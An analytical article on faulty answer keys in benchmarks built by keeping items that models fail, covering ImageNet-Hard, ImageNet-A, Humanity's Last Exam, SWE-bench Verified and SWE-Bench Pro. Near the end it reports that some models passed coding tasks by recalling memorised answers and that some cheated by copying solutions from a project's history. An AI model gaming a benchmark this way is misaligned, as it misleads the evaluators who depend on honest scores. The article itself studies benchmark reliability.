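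| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

### Where the curve fails

On ImageNet-V2, the curve underestimates the rate of wrong labels for the two stricter screens. The measured rates come from the relabelling in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had suggested. When Guo instead used the judgements of two AI models, corrected for their known error rates, the curve was slightly too high for the strictest screen: it predicted 58%, but the measured rate was 53%. The curve's error on new photographs therefore depends on how wrong labels are identified.

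The curve was also too low for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of its test labels disagree with the most common human answer, but the strictest screens built from the best classifiers left between 13 and 36 pictures, about half of which had wrong labels. The average error across all the CIFAR-10 screens was 10.1 points. Guo's explanation is that these classifiers hardly ever get a correctly labelled picture wrong. The most accurate one gets only 0.8% of the test set wrong. ImageNet still has many correctly labelled photographs that good models get wrong, such as cluttered scenes and closely related species. If models can answer nearly all the correctly keyed questions in a benchmark, it would probably resemble CIFAR-10 more than ImageNet, and the curve would be too low.

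The curve's largest error is an overestimate for ImageNet-A's rule, where it predicts 60% wrong labels but only 24% are wrong. The curve bases its prediction on the share of photographs that survive, and cutting the choice from 1,000 classes to 200 lowers that share without making wrong labels more common among the surviving photographs.

ImageNet-A's rule also selects hard photographs that are correctly labelled. In these, the object typically fills 21% of the frame, compared with 44% in all photographs of the same classes. Taesiri and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the released ImageNet-A, where enlarging each picture and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

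### The released versions of ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

These replays leave out the checks that people made after the screen. Guo audited two of the released benchmarks to see what remained after those checks.

Half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet's validation set, some with added effects such as fog or snow. Guo matched 5,646 of them to their originals, and ReImageNet is clear enough to check the answer keys for 5,464 of these. For 1,772 of those 5,464 images, or 32%, every answer that the benchmark accepts is wrong.

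Taesiri and colleagues had tried hard to prevent this. They started with 13,925 images and removed 295 that were obviously unusable. The first author then checked all the rest and flagged 3,133 as doubtful. Forty-one students helped to check those, and the team removed 2,280, then later another 370 from classes that overlap. But because the students checked only the flagged images, more than 90% of the final benchmark relied on the first author's judgement alone. The team estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong, but didn't describe how it inspected them.

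ReaL's crowdworkers had already rejected every suggested class, including the original label, for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet-Hard accepts both the original label and ReaL's labels, so where ReaL had no label for an image, the rejected original label became the answer key.

For the other half of ImageNet-Hard, which includes sketches and photographs of objects in odd positions, Guo had a volunteer label 200 images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 images and judged the dataset's label wrong for 41% of them. The true figure may be higher, because this volunteer missed 4 of 14 known errors in the test described earlier. It could also be lower, because some of the labels judged wrong may correctly name objects that can't be recognised in the picture.

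The same volunteer labelled 200 images from ImageNet-A, reaching a decision on 140 and marking the other 60 as unclear. Of the 140, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5 to 16%). That is about the same as in ImageNet as a whole, so there is no measurable sign that the screen raised the error rate. This doesn't prove that the screen had no effect, because only 6.5% of the original validation labels are wrong for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Depending on how many of the unclear images are mislabelled, between 7% and 37% of all 200 labels could also be wrong.

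Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels, or 5.8%, are wrong. They took the 3,541 images on which two very different models agreed and found that the shared answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, shared answers are wrong 2.6% of the time by the new labels. The researchers attributed the difference to wrong labels in ImageNet-A. But its photographs were chosen for being hard, so the two models may make the same mistake more often on them, and the true minimum could be lower.

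ImageNet-A most likely turned out so much cleaner than ImageNet-Hard because an image entered it only if someone judged it good, whereas ImageNet-Hard kept any image that its reviewers didn't notice was bad. Graduate students who had memorised the classes spent several months choosing clear photographs of a single object for ImageNet-A. For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 fooled the models. After limiting how often the same confusion could appear, they had 1,452, and from these they picked 80 by hand, or about 1 in 18. ImageNet-Hard's reviewers kept about 5 in 6 of the images they started with.

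### Scores and rankings after correction

On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, about half of the errors made by the most accurate of the 103 models were on images with no correct accepted answer. Adding the corrected classes to the accepted answers raises the model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this scoring still gives it credit for matching wrong labels.

Guo also scored the models using only the classes that are really in each image, leaving out images that contain none. On this measure, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost it for 13% of its former successes, but it had nearly twice as many successes as errors, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The models' ranking changed little, and none of the top ten moved more than two places.

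Corrections can matter more for conclusions about a type of model. On the original labels, the 22 models that match images to text scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than expected from their ordinary ImageNet scores. After corrections to the whole benchmark, they scored 2.1 points higher than expected. But AI models supplied the corrections for the half that doesn't come from ImageNet, and one of the models that suggested the alternative answers was an image-text model. On the half that people had relabelled, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

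### How far the figures can be trusted

Guo, the paper's only author, directed AI coding agents that wrote and ran the experiments. The code and data are due for release later, so outsiders can't yet repeat the counts.

The two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of photographs. Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong under at least one of them, only 3,008 are wrong under both. The effect appears under both, with the share of wrong labels rising from 15.7% to 69% under ReaL and from 11.1% to 61% under ReImageNet. But both may exaggerate it. For ReaL, nobody checked the labels that all the models matched, so any wrong labels among them count as correct. ReImageNet's annotators examined every photograph, but they could see a model's suggestions, which may have nudged them towards the models' answers. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

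Most of the evidence also concerns photographs with one label from a fixed list. A wrong label often resembles the right one, so a model may match it through an understandable mistake. A model is much less likely to match a wrong number in a mathematics answer key by accident, so more wrong keys may pass a strict screen in mathematics. On VQA v2, the ImageNet curve predicted the share of disputed answers, though not of wrong ones, to within 1.6 points on average.

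*MMGist* (2026) covers a wider range of questions about images. It tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, and all 12 failed 695 of them. Inspection found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective. Nobody inspected the rest, so the base error rate is unknown, but it would be about 4% if ImageNet's curve applied.

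## Humanity's Last Exam: 70,000 attempts, 2,500 questions

People could settle most disputes about ImageNet's labels by looking at the photograph. Answers to research-level questions take much longer to check, and Humanity's Last Exam had about 13,000 such questions to review. Estimates of the share of doubtful items in the finished exam range from 15% to nearly 30%.

The exam is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They released it in January 2025. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects. About 41% are on mathematics, 11% on biology and medicine, 10% on computer science, 9% on physics and 7% on chemistry. Roughly three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice with at least five options.

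### From attempts to questions

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and others with graduate degrees. Each contributor entered a question, an answer and a rationale (a written solution explaining the answer). Several leading models of the time then tried the question. Every model had to fail if the question required an exact answer, but one was allowed to succeed if it was multiple-choice, because that model might have guessed. This allowance makes a large difference for very hard questions. If six models guess at random among five options, there is a 26% chance that all six are wrong and a 66% chance that at most one is right.

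*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam's paper that appeared in *Nature*, gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | over 70,000 | |
| Questions that the models failed | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Public exam | 2,500 | 42% |

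The organisers also kept some of the approved questions private, so that they could detect models that had memorised the public ones.

Contributors could revise a question and try again, so several attempts could be versions of the same question. There were about 5.4 attempts for each question that passed. The organisers also encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by altering the number of options, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

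The prizes totalled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. In the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, workers could earn money just by making a model fail. Here, the organisers chose the winners, but contributors still needed a model failure to win anything, because questions that the models answered correctly never reached the judges. Contributors also had a reason to be careful, because their names and institutions went with their questions.

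After the launch, the organisers asked the public to report mistakes and questions whose answers were easy to find online. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, they accepted reports until 21 March 2025, replaced the flagged questions, and finalised the set of 2,500 questions on 3 April.

Models still scored slightly above zero on the finished exam, with 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. "Humanity's Last Exam" attributes this to chance, since a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. The makers chose not to rerun the screen to remove the questions that models later got right. This probably also kept the share of wrong answer keys lower, because further attempts would have removed sound questions faster than ones with wrong keys.

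### Five minutes for each solution

The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor make it clear and give it a single answer. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best of the revised questions. But reviewers did not have to verify a question's whole rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes, as Phan and colleagues explain.

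Cost is an obvious reason. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to solve one of these questions. Having one specialist solve each of the 13,000 would cost $2.6 million, more than five times the prize money. Solving only the final 2,500 would cost $500,000, the same as the total prize money.

In five minutes, a reviewer can often notice that a question is vague, too easy or open to two readings, but can rarely find a wrong step in a long derivation, especially if the contributor knows the subject better. So this review probably catches many ambiguous questions and misses many wrong answer keys.

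### Published evidence against the answers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested an agent on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in those subjects. The audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

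FutureHouse blamed the way the exam's makers had collected the questions. Contributors had to submit questions that models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to confirm that the contributors' answers were right.

One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element that researchers in Russia first made in 2002, one atom at a time. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, so it is arguably a noble gas, and the odd date in the question is a hint that it is the intended answer. But calculations suggest that in bulk it would be a fairly reactive solid. Each atom also lasts only about a millisecond, so it is unclear whether oganesson counts as part of the Earth's matter in 2002. A chemist who takes the question to be about naturally occurring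 gases will answer radon. The question is therefore ambiguous, even if the key is right on the contributor's reading.

In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online discussion of the audit, Metacelsus gives this question as an example of how contributors "optimized for 'gotchas'" instead of depth. Revising a question until models fail it naturally leads to this, since a trick is much easier to think of than a deep problem.

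Another disputed question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. Some of the options are species from New Zealand. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies there in the late 19th or early 20th century, although the insects never became established. This undermines one argument for ruling those options out, which is that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so nobody can have recorded one eating them. To be sure of the answer key, a reviewer would need to know what snakeflies eat, where they live and whether they were ever introduced to New Zealand, which few people could establish in five minutes.

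Published evidence can contradict a correct answer, because the evidence may be outdated or mistaken. FutureHouse's 29% may therefore include some sound questions. It may also leave out wrong keys on subjects with no relevant published work.

### The makers' audits

Phan and colleagues ran two rounds of their own audits. In each round, students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full. If a student disagreed with the key, the student, the organisers and the original contributor discussed it until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers looked for other questions with the same kinds of fault, such as answers that depended on rounding, and revised or removed them. The second round found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found a similar rate of wrong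 or unphysical answers, 16 in 99, in its sample of the exam's physics questions.

In response to FutureHouse, the exam's makers also had several experts review questions on biology, chemistry and health, and put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question on which even one expert dissented, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed.

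Counting a question as wrong whenever any reviewer rejects it can overstate an exam's error rate. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound questions, independently of one another, about 27% of sound questions will get at least one rejection. An exam with no mistakes would then appear to be more than a quarter wrong.

Going by the majority has the opposite problem. If each reviewer has only a one-in-three chance of noticing a subtle error, at least two of the three will notice it only 26% of the time, while at least one will notice it 70% of the time. A single dissent is therefore a good reason to recheck the answer, though the result depends on how well people do that.

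Phan and colleagues relied on discussion. They report cases in which one reviewer knew of something that confirmed the answer and that others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. They also say that the exam deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own research, some of which isn't in the literature. It would be unreasonable to judge such questions without hearing from the contributor.

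But the contributor also wants the question to stay in the exam, has spent the most time on it and can appeal to experience that nobody else can check. A mistaken contributor may well persuade a student who is less sure of the subject. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, the question tests whether a model agrees with one person, and an independent audit can't show whether the answer is right.

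The makers also object that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for proof that the chosen option was true. This is a fair criticism of some verdicts. It doesn't apply to questions with exact answers, which make up about three-quarters of the exam, though perhaps a smaller share of the part FutureHouse examined.

### An audit of all 2,500 questions

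In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues, a team from Alibaba and its AI group Qwen, published the first version of HLE-Verified, which covers the whole exam. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately. The team also had several models try each question eight times to find where their answers persistently differed from the key. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether to keep each question unchanged.

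If a question's fault seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and models generated others. Experts chose or combined these, changing as little as possible. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain.

More than 27% of the exam may have been sound, because many of the revisions corrected only the rationale, which has no effect on a model's mark. A question also counted as uncertain if the team lacked the specialist needed to check it, or if the experts couldn't agree.

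The models' scores can be used to estimate how many revisions changed the question or the key. On all the text-only questions, correcting the faults raised GPT-5.2's score by 9.95 points. On the questions whose wording or key had changed, its score rose by 38.04 points. If the rest of its score stayed the same, then:

share of questions changed = 9.95 ÷ 38.04 = 26%

Five of the seven models with published figures give almost exactly this result, and the other two give 24% and 29%. The exam has roughly 2,150 text-only questions, so the wording or the key must have changed in about 560 of them. If the questions with images needed such changes equally often, the total would be about 650. The other revisions, nearly 500 of the 1,143, would then have affected only the rationale.

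Most of the 560 questions probably had wrong keys, not just bad wording. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues did not keep as they were, more than 92% had valid wording, but 36.8% had an invalid answer. The figures for biology and medicine are almost the same, with 38.2% of answers invalid. At least four-fifths of the faulty questions in these subjects therefore had an invalid answer, even if none had both faults. If the same is true of the other subjects, between 21% and 26% of the text-only questions, or about 450 to 560, had an invalid answer. The lower figure could still be too high, because bad wording was more common in chemistry.

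"Invalid" includes answers that were incomplete or badly formatted, but plain errors made up 97% of the answer faults in biology and medicine, 89% in mathematics, and about 70% in chemistry.

One would expect this from reviewers who read the questions carefully but seldom solved them. It also supports FutureHouse's estimate. If 73% of the biology and medicine questions failed the initial check, the same share as in the whole exam, about 28% of all the questions in those subjects had an invalid answer. The exam's makers put the figure for biology, chemistry and health at 18%.

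### Clear errors and arguable ones

Some of the corrections are easy to confirm. One mathematics question asked for a formula for the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry. The original formula failed when Zhai and colleagues worked out small cases, and a standard argument gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 instead. In a medical question, a patient had lost all function in the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network that runs through the brainstem, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. A chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions.

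Other corrections are more open to argument. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way of making language models faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next few words, and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The probability of accepting a word is:

acceptance probability = min(1, target model's probability ÷ draft model's probability)

The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model wrote the draft and checked it, as a test that the system was working. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate should be exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1", because computer chips process the draft and the check slightly differently, and rounding makes the two probabilities slightly unequal. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to 1, arguing that the contributor had confused a property of the hardware with a property of the algorithm.

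Both answers are partly right. An engineer who ran this check would probably see a rate just below 1, and the contributor may have learned this by running it. Phan and colleagues wanted this kind of practical knowledge in the exam. The defect is in the question, which could be about either theory or practice, and changing the key doesn't fix that.

The corrections may also have favoured the models' own answers. When a model helped with the repairs, its input included earlier model responses as well as the original key and rationale. If experts sometimes accepted a mistake the models shared, models would score too well on the corrected questions. Experts made the final decisions, though, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

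### What the corrections did to scores

On the full text-only exam, the seven models gained 7.8 to 11.5 points, and their ranking stayed the same except that two tied models moved slightly apart. On the questions whose wording or key had changed, they gained 30 to 40 points and the ranking changed. GPT-5.2 rose from third (14%) to first (52%), and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first (20%) to second (50%). A model's lead on the original versions of these questions mostly reflected how often it matched faulty keys.

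The corrections also change what the exam shows about overconfidence, because a model that is confident and right appears overconfident if the key is wrong. Models must give a confidence level with each answer, and most of those tested in the *Nature* paper had calibration errors above 70%, on a scale where 0% is perfect. The makers took this as evidence that models don't recognise the limits of their knowledge. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. On the whole text-only exam, it fell from 45% to 36%, so wrong keys explain some, but not most, of the apparent overconfidence.

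When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. Low confidence might therefore help organisers find ambiguous questions. It can't reveal a wrong key in the same way, because the models aren't given the key.

### The highest score that correct answers can earn

A model that answers every question correctly will still lose marks if some answer keys are wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools such as web search, 25.8 points short of a perfect score. The table shows the highest score a model could get through correct answers alone, and how much of Fable 5.2's shortfall the doubtful items could explain. The last column assumes that Fable 5.2 matches the key on 20% of the doubtful items, the highest rate Zhai and colleagues measured for earlier models.

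| Estimate | Doubtful items | Highest score from correct answers | Part of the 25.8 points explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' general audit | 15.4% | 84.6% | 48% |
| Makers' biology, chemistry and health audit | 18% | 82% | 56% |
| The same, if one dissent is enough | 25% | 75% | 78% |
| HLE-Verified, changed wording or key | 26% | 74% | 81% |
| FutureHouse | 29% | 71% | 90% |

The estimates for biology and chemistry apply to the whole exam only if other subjects are equally bad, and the HLE-Verified estimate covers only text questions. For some doubtful questions, a correct answer would still match the key, as with the oganesson question if the solver spots the trick. If only wrong keys count and they make up 21% of the exam, the highest score under HLE-Verified would be 79% instead of 74%.

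Even so, flaws in the exam could account for at least about half of the marks that Fable 5.2 missed. The model answered about 84% of the sound questions correctly by the makers' estimate, and about 93% by HLE-Verified's. If HLE-Verified's estimate is right, the exam has little left to measure.

Fable 5.2's score also loosely limits how many of the exam's questions can be faulty. HLE-Verified's 26% counts none of the 689 uncertain questions as faulty. If a quarter of them are, correct answers could earn at most about 67%. To reach 74.2%, Fable 5.2 would have to match at least 22% of the faulty keys, even if it answered every sound question correctly. This is possible, particularly for a model that can search the web, since the exam and its keys are public. But if the error rate were much higher, the model would have to match an implausible number of wrong answers or have found them online.

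The makers' private questions are useful for detecting a model that has memorised the public answer keys, but less useful for detecting wrong keys, because they went through the same screening and reviews as the public ones.

### A smaller, refined exam

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Such a set can be more informative than the full exam. For a model that scores about 70%, cutting the exam from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the standard error only from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, while removing many wrong answer keys can change the score by much more.

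However, if an exam's makers refine it by dropping every question on which strong models disagree with the key, they will remove most of the wrong keys but also the sound questions that those models can't yet answer. Scores will then rise both because fewer keys are wrong and because the remaining questions are easier. To keep the hard questions, specialists have to solve each disputed one and check whether the key is right. Scores on HLE-Diamond also can't be compared directly with scores on the original exam, because the two contain different mixes of questions.

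### How much of this did the screen cause?

FutureHouse's explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the failure screen raised the error rate. Specialists writing difficult questions would make some mistakes even without a screen, and the audits cover only questions that passed it. Measuring the screen's effect would also require the error rate among drafts that models answered correctly.

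If all 70,000 attempts had been separate drafts, about 19% of drafts passed the screen. Suppose a defective draft had a 90% chance of passing, which is near the top of the range implied by HLE-Verified. The screen would then have multiplied the share of defective items by about five, so a base error rate of roughly 3% would be enough to produce the makers' 15.4%, and roughly 5% would produce HLE-Verified's 26%. This probably overstates the effect, because many of the attempts were revisions of the same question.

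The other calculation compares the models' failure rates on the corrected questions before and after repair. The models failed the original versions about 1.7 times as often as the repaired ones. With that ratio, the base error rate would have to be about 10% to produce the makers' figure and 17% to produce HLE-Verified's, and the screen would have raised the share of defective items by only about half. This probably understates the screen's effect, because the repaired questions come from the hard minority that the screening models had already failed.

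A base error rate of 10% is quite possible, as it is close to the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues found in GSM8K, which nobody had screened for model failure. Both calculations leave out the expert review, which must have removed some defective questions, so the true base error rates were probably higher than calculated. If the organisers still have the rejected drafts, they could replace this guesswork with a measurement by asking the same kind of auditors to solve a random 200 of them.

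## The coding and physics problems that models still fail

SWE-bench is a widely used coding benchmark whose problems come from the ordinary records of software projects and weren't chosen to defeat a model. But once strong models have solved most of a benchmark, looking only at the remaining failures has the same effect as requiring tasks that models fail.

### How hidden tests grade a code change

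The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects. In such a project, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer then submits a pull request, a set of changes that deals with the issue and usually adds some tests. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It writes its own change, called a patch, and a program runs two groups of tests on the result:

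- tests that failed on the old code and pass with the developer's fix
- regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and show whether the patch has broken anything else.

These tests are the answer key, and the model must pass all of them without seeing them. A developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, so they may check details of that fix that the issue doesn't mention, and a different fix that also solves the problem can fail.

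In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, according to *RoboBugBench* (2026). The sample wasn't limited to problems that models had failed, so this very high figure is a base error rate. OpenAI released 500 of the better problems as SWE-bench Verified.

### The 138 problems that o3 did not reliably solve

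By early 2026, progress on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

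| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce implementation details that the problem doesn't state | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions that the problem doesn't request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

That makes 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because the engineers didn't review the other 362. If nobody could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which the leading models had almost reached.

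One of the narrow tests belongs to a problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. According to the issue, this tool ignores type hints, which are notes that record what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. If a model's solution produces the right diagrams but uses a different function name, the import fails and the tests can't run. Studying the surrounding code doesn't help much, because the function doesn't exist yet. The item is therefore unfair, although OpenAI notes that some models might happen to choose the same name.

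The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division by *p*. The issue says that the function misses a root. One of its examples amounts to solving:

*x*<sup>5</sup> ≡ 17 × 17 (mod 17)

The right-hand side is a multiple of 17, so *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when *p* isn't prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the benchmark's description includes only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. A solver can't reasonably infer those issues from the description, so this item is unfair too.

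Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the 500 problems were flawed. To get this figure, they inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They were deliberately strict to get an upper limit, but OpenAI's minimum is well above it. They assumed that the problems most of the systems solved were sound, and they had far fewer reviewers than OpenAI. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

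### Passing a task that should be impossible

A model can pass a defective item because it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's developers did add it in version 4.1.

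A good memory for Django's release notes is useful to a programmer who just wants working code. But as a benchmark result, the pass shows that the model had seen the answer, and training a model on the task would reward it for remembering.

OpenAI then tested how much models had memorized about the problems. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a developer's comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 could have given the solutions away while questioning them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

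These tests show that the models had memorised some of the problems, but not how many of the 31 passes came from memory. Models may also have passed by guessing a natural function name, and the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. It is also unclear how later models passed flawed problems. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 problems. Even if all of those were among OpenAI's 82, it must have passed more than 50 problems with serious flaws.

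If an organiser screens new tasks with a model that remembers the hidden requirements, the model passes some defective tasks and the organiser drops them as too easy. Exposure to the answers therefore lowers *w*, the chance that a defective item survives the failure screen.

### Checking all 500 problems

OpenAI's audit can't show how much the selection raised the error rate, because nobody reviewed the problems that o3 solved. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) partly addresses this by having two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of all 500 problems and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. The paper flagged a problem only if both models answered yes. On a separate set of tasks with known verdicts, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

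The pair flagged 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the problems that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, and 5% of the problems that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

These results provide values for *w* and *r* in the formula for the survivor error rate. On average, the 30 submissions failed 69% of the flagged problems and 12% of the others, so *w* ÷ *r* is about 5.8. A typical submission would then fail about 81 flagged problems and 46 others. Flagged problems make up 23% of all the problems but 64% of these failures, which is close to the 59.4% that OpenAI's engineers found by a different method.

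The two models might have mistaken difficult problems for unfair ones, so Aggarwal and Hu checked for this in two ways. First, they compared flagged and unflagged problems that human annotators had rated as equally difficult. At every difficulty level, the submissions' solve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on the flagged problems.

For the second check, they had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the few they inspected missed a related case that the original test had covered. So 61% is an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct.

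In some cases, the original test was clearly at fault. Another Pylint issue is a request that the program store its data in a named standard location instead of its current folder. The hidden test contradicts the issue by requiring a third location, the folder for temporary cache files, so this item has a wrong key. None of the 30 submissions passed the test, but all 30 passed when Aggarwal and Hu loosened it to accept other sensible locations.

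### Wrong patches that pass

Hidden tests can also be too weak, and studying failures won't reveal that. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and used them to recheck patches that had passed. The new tests rejected about 20% of those patches, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

But stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they were tied to how the original developer had written the fix. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that further tests rejected 26.8% of patches that had previously passed. It counts any difference from the original fix that a test can detect as an error, so this figure may include some valid alternatives.

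Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers which patches they would merge, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes.

Correcting only a model's failures can therefore give a misleading score. Each correction either raises the score or leaves it unchanged, while incorrect patches that passed still count as successes.

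### SWE-Bench Pro and a withdrawn recommendation

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In July it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter had looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed:

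- AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The other 445 tasks had passed the automatic filter, but nobody reviewed them in depth.

Narrow and wide tests were again among the main faults, though OpenAI now called them overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. Some prompts were also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

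The fourth fault was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Weak tests may help explain how the leading model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers listed 249 tasks as broken, which left only 482 others, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the tasks on the list. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models cheated by copying the solution from a project's history.

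OpenAI has an interest in these results, since both benchmarks score its models, and a finding that the tests are broken makes a model's failures look less serious. One of its models also determined which problems the engineers reviewed in the first audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the second audit came out as OpenAI was releasing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified itself and presented it as a more reliable test in its announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The evidence of memorised answers also casts doubt on OpenAI's own scores.

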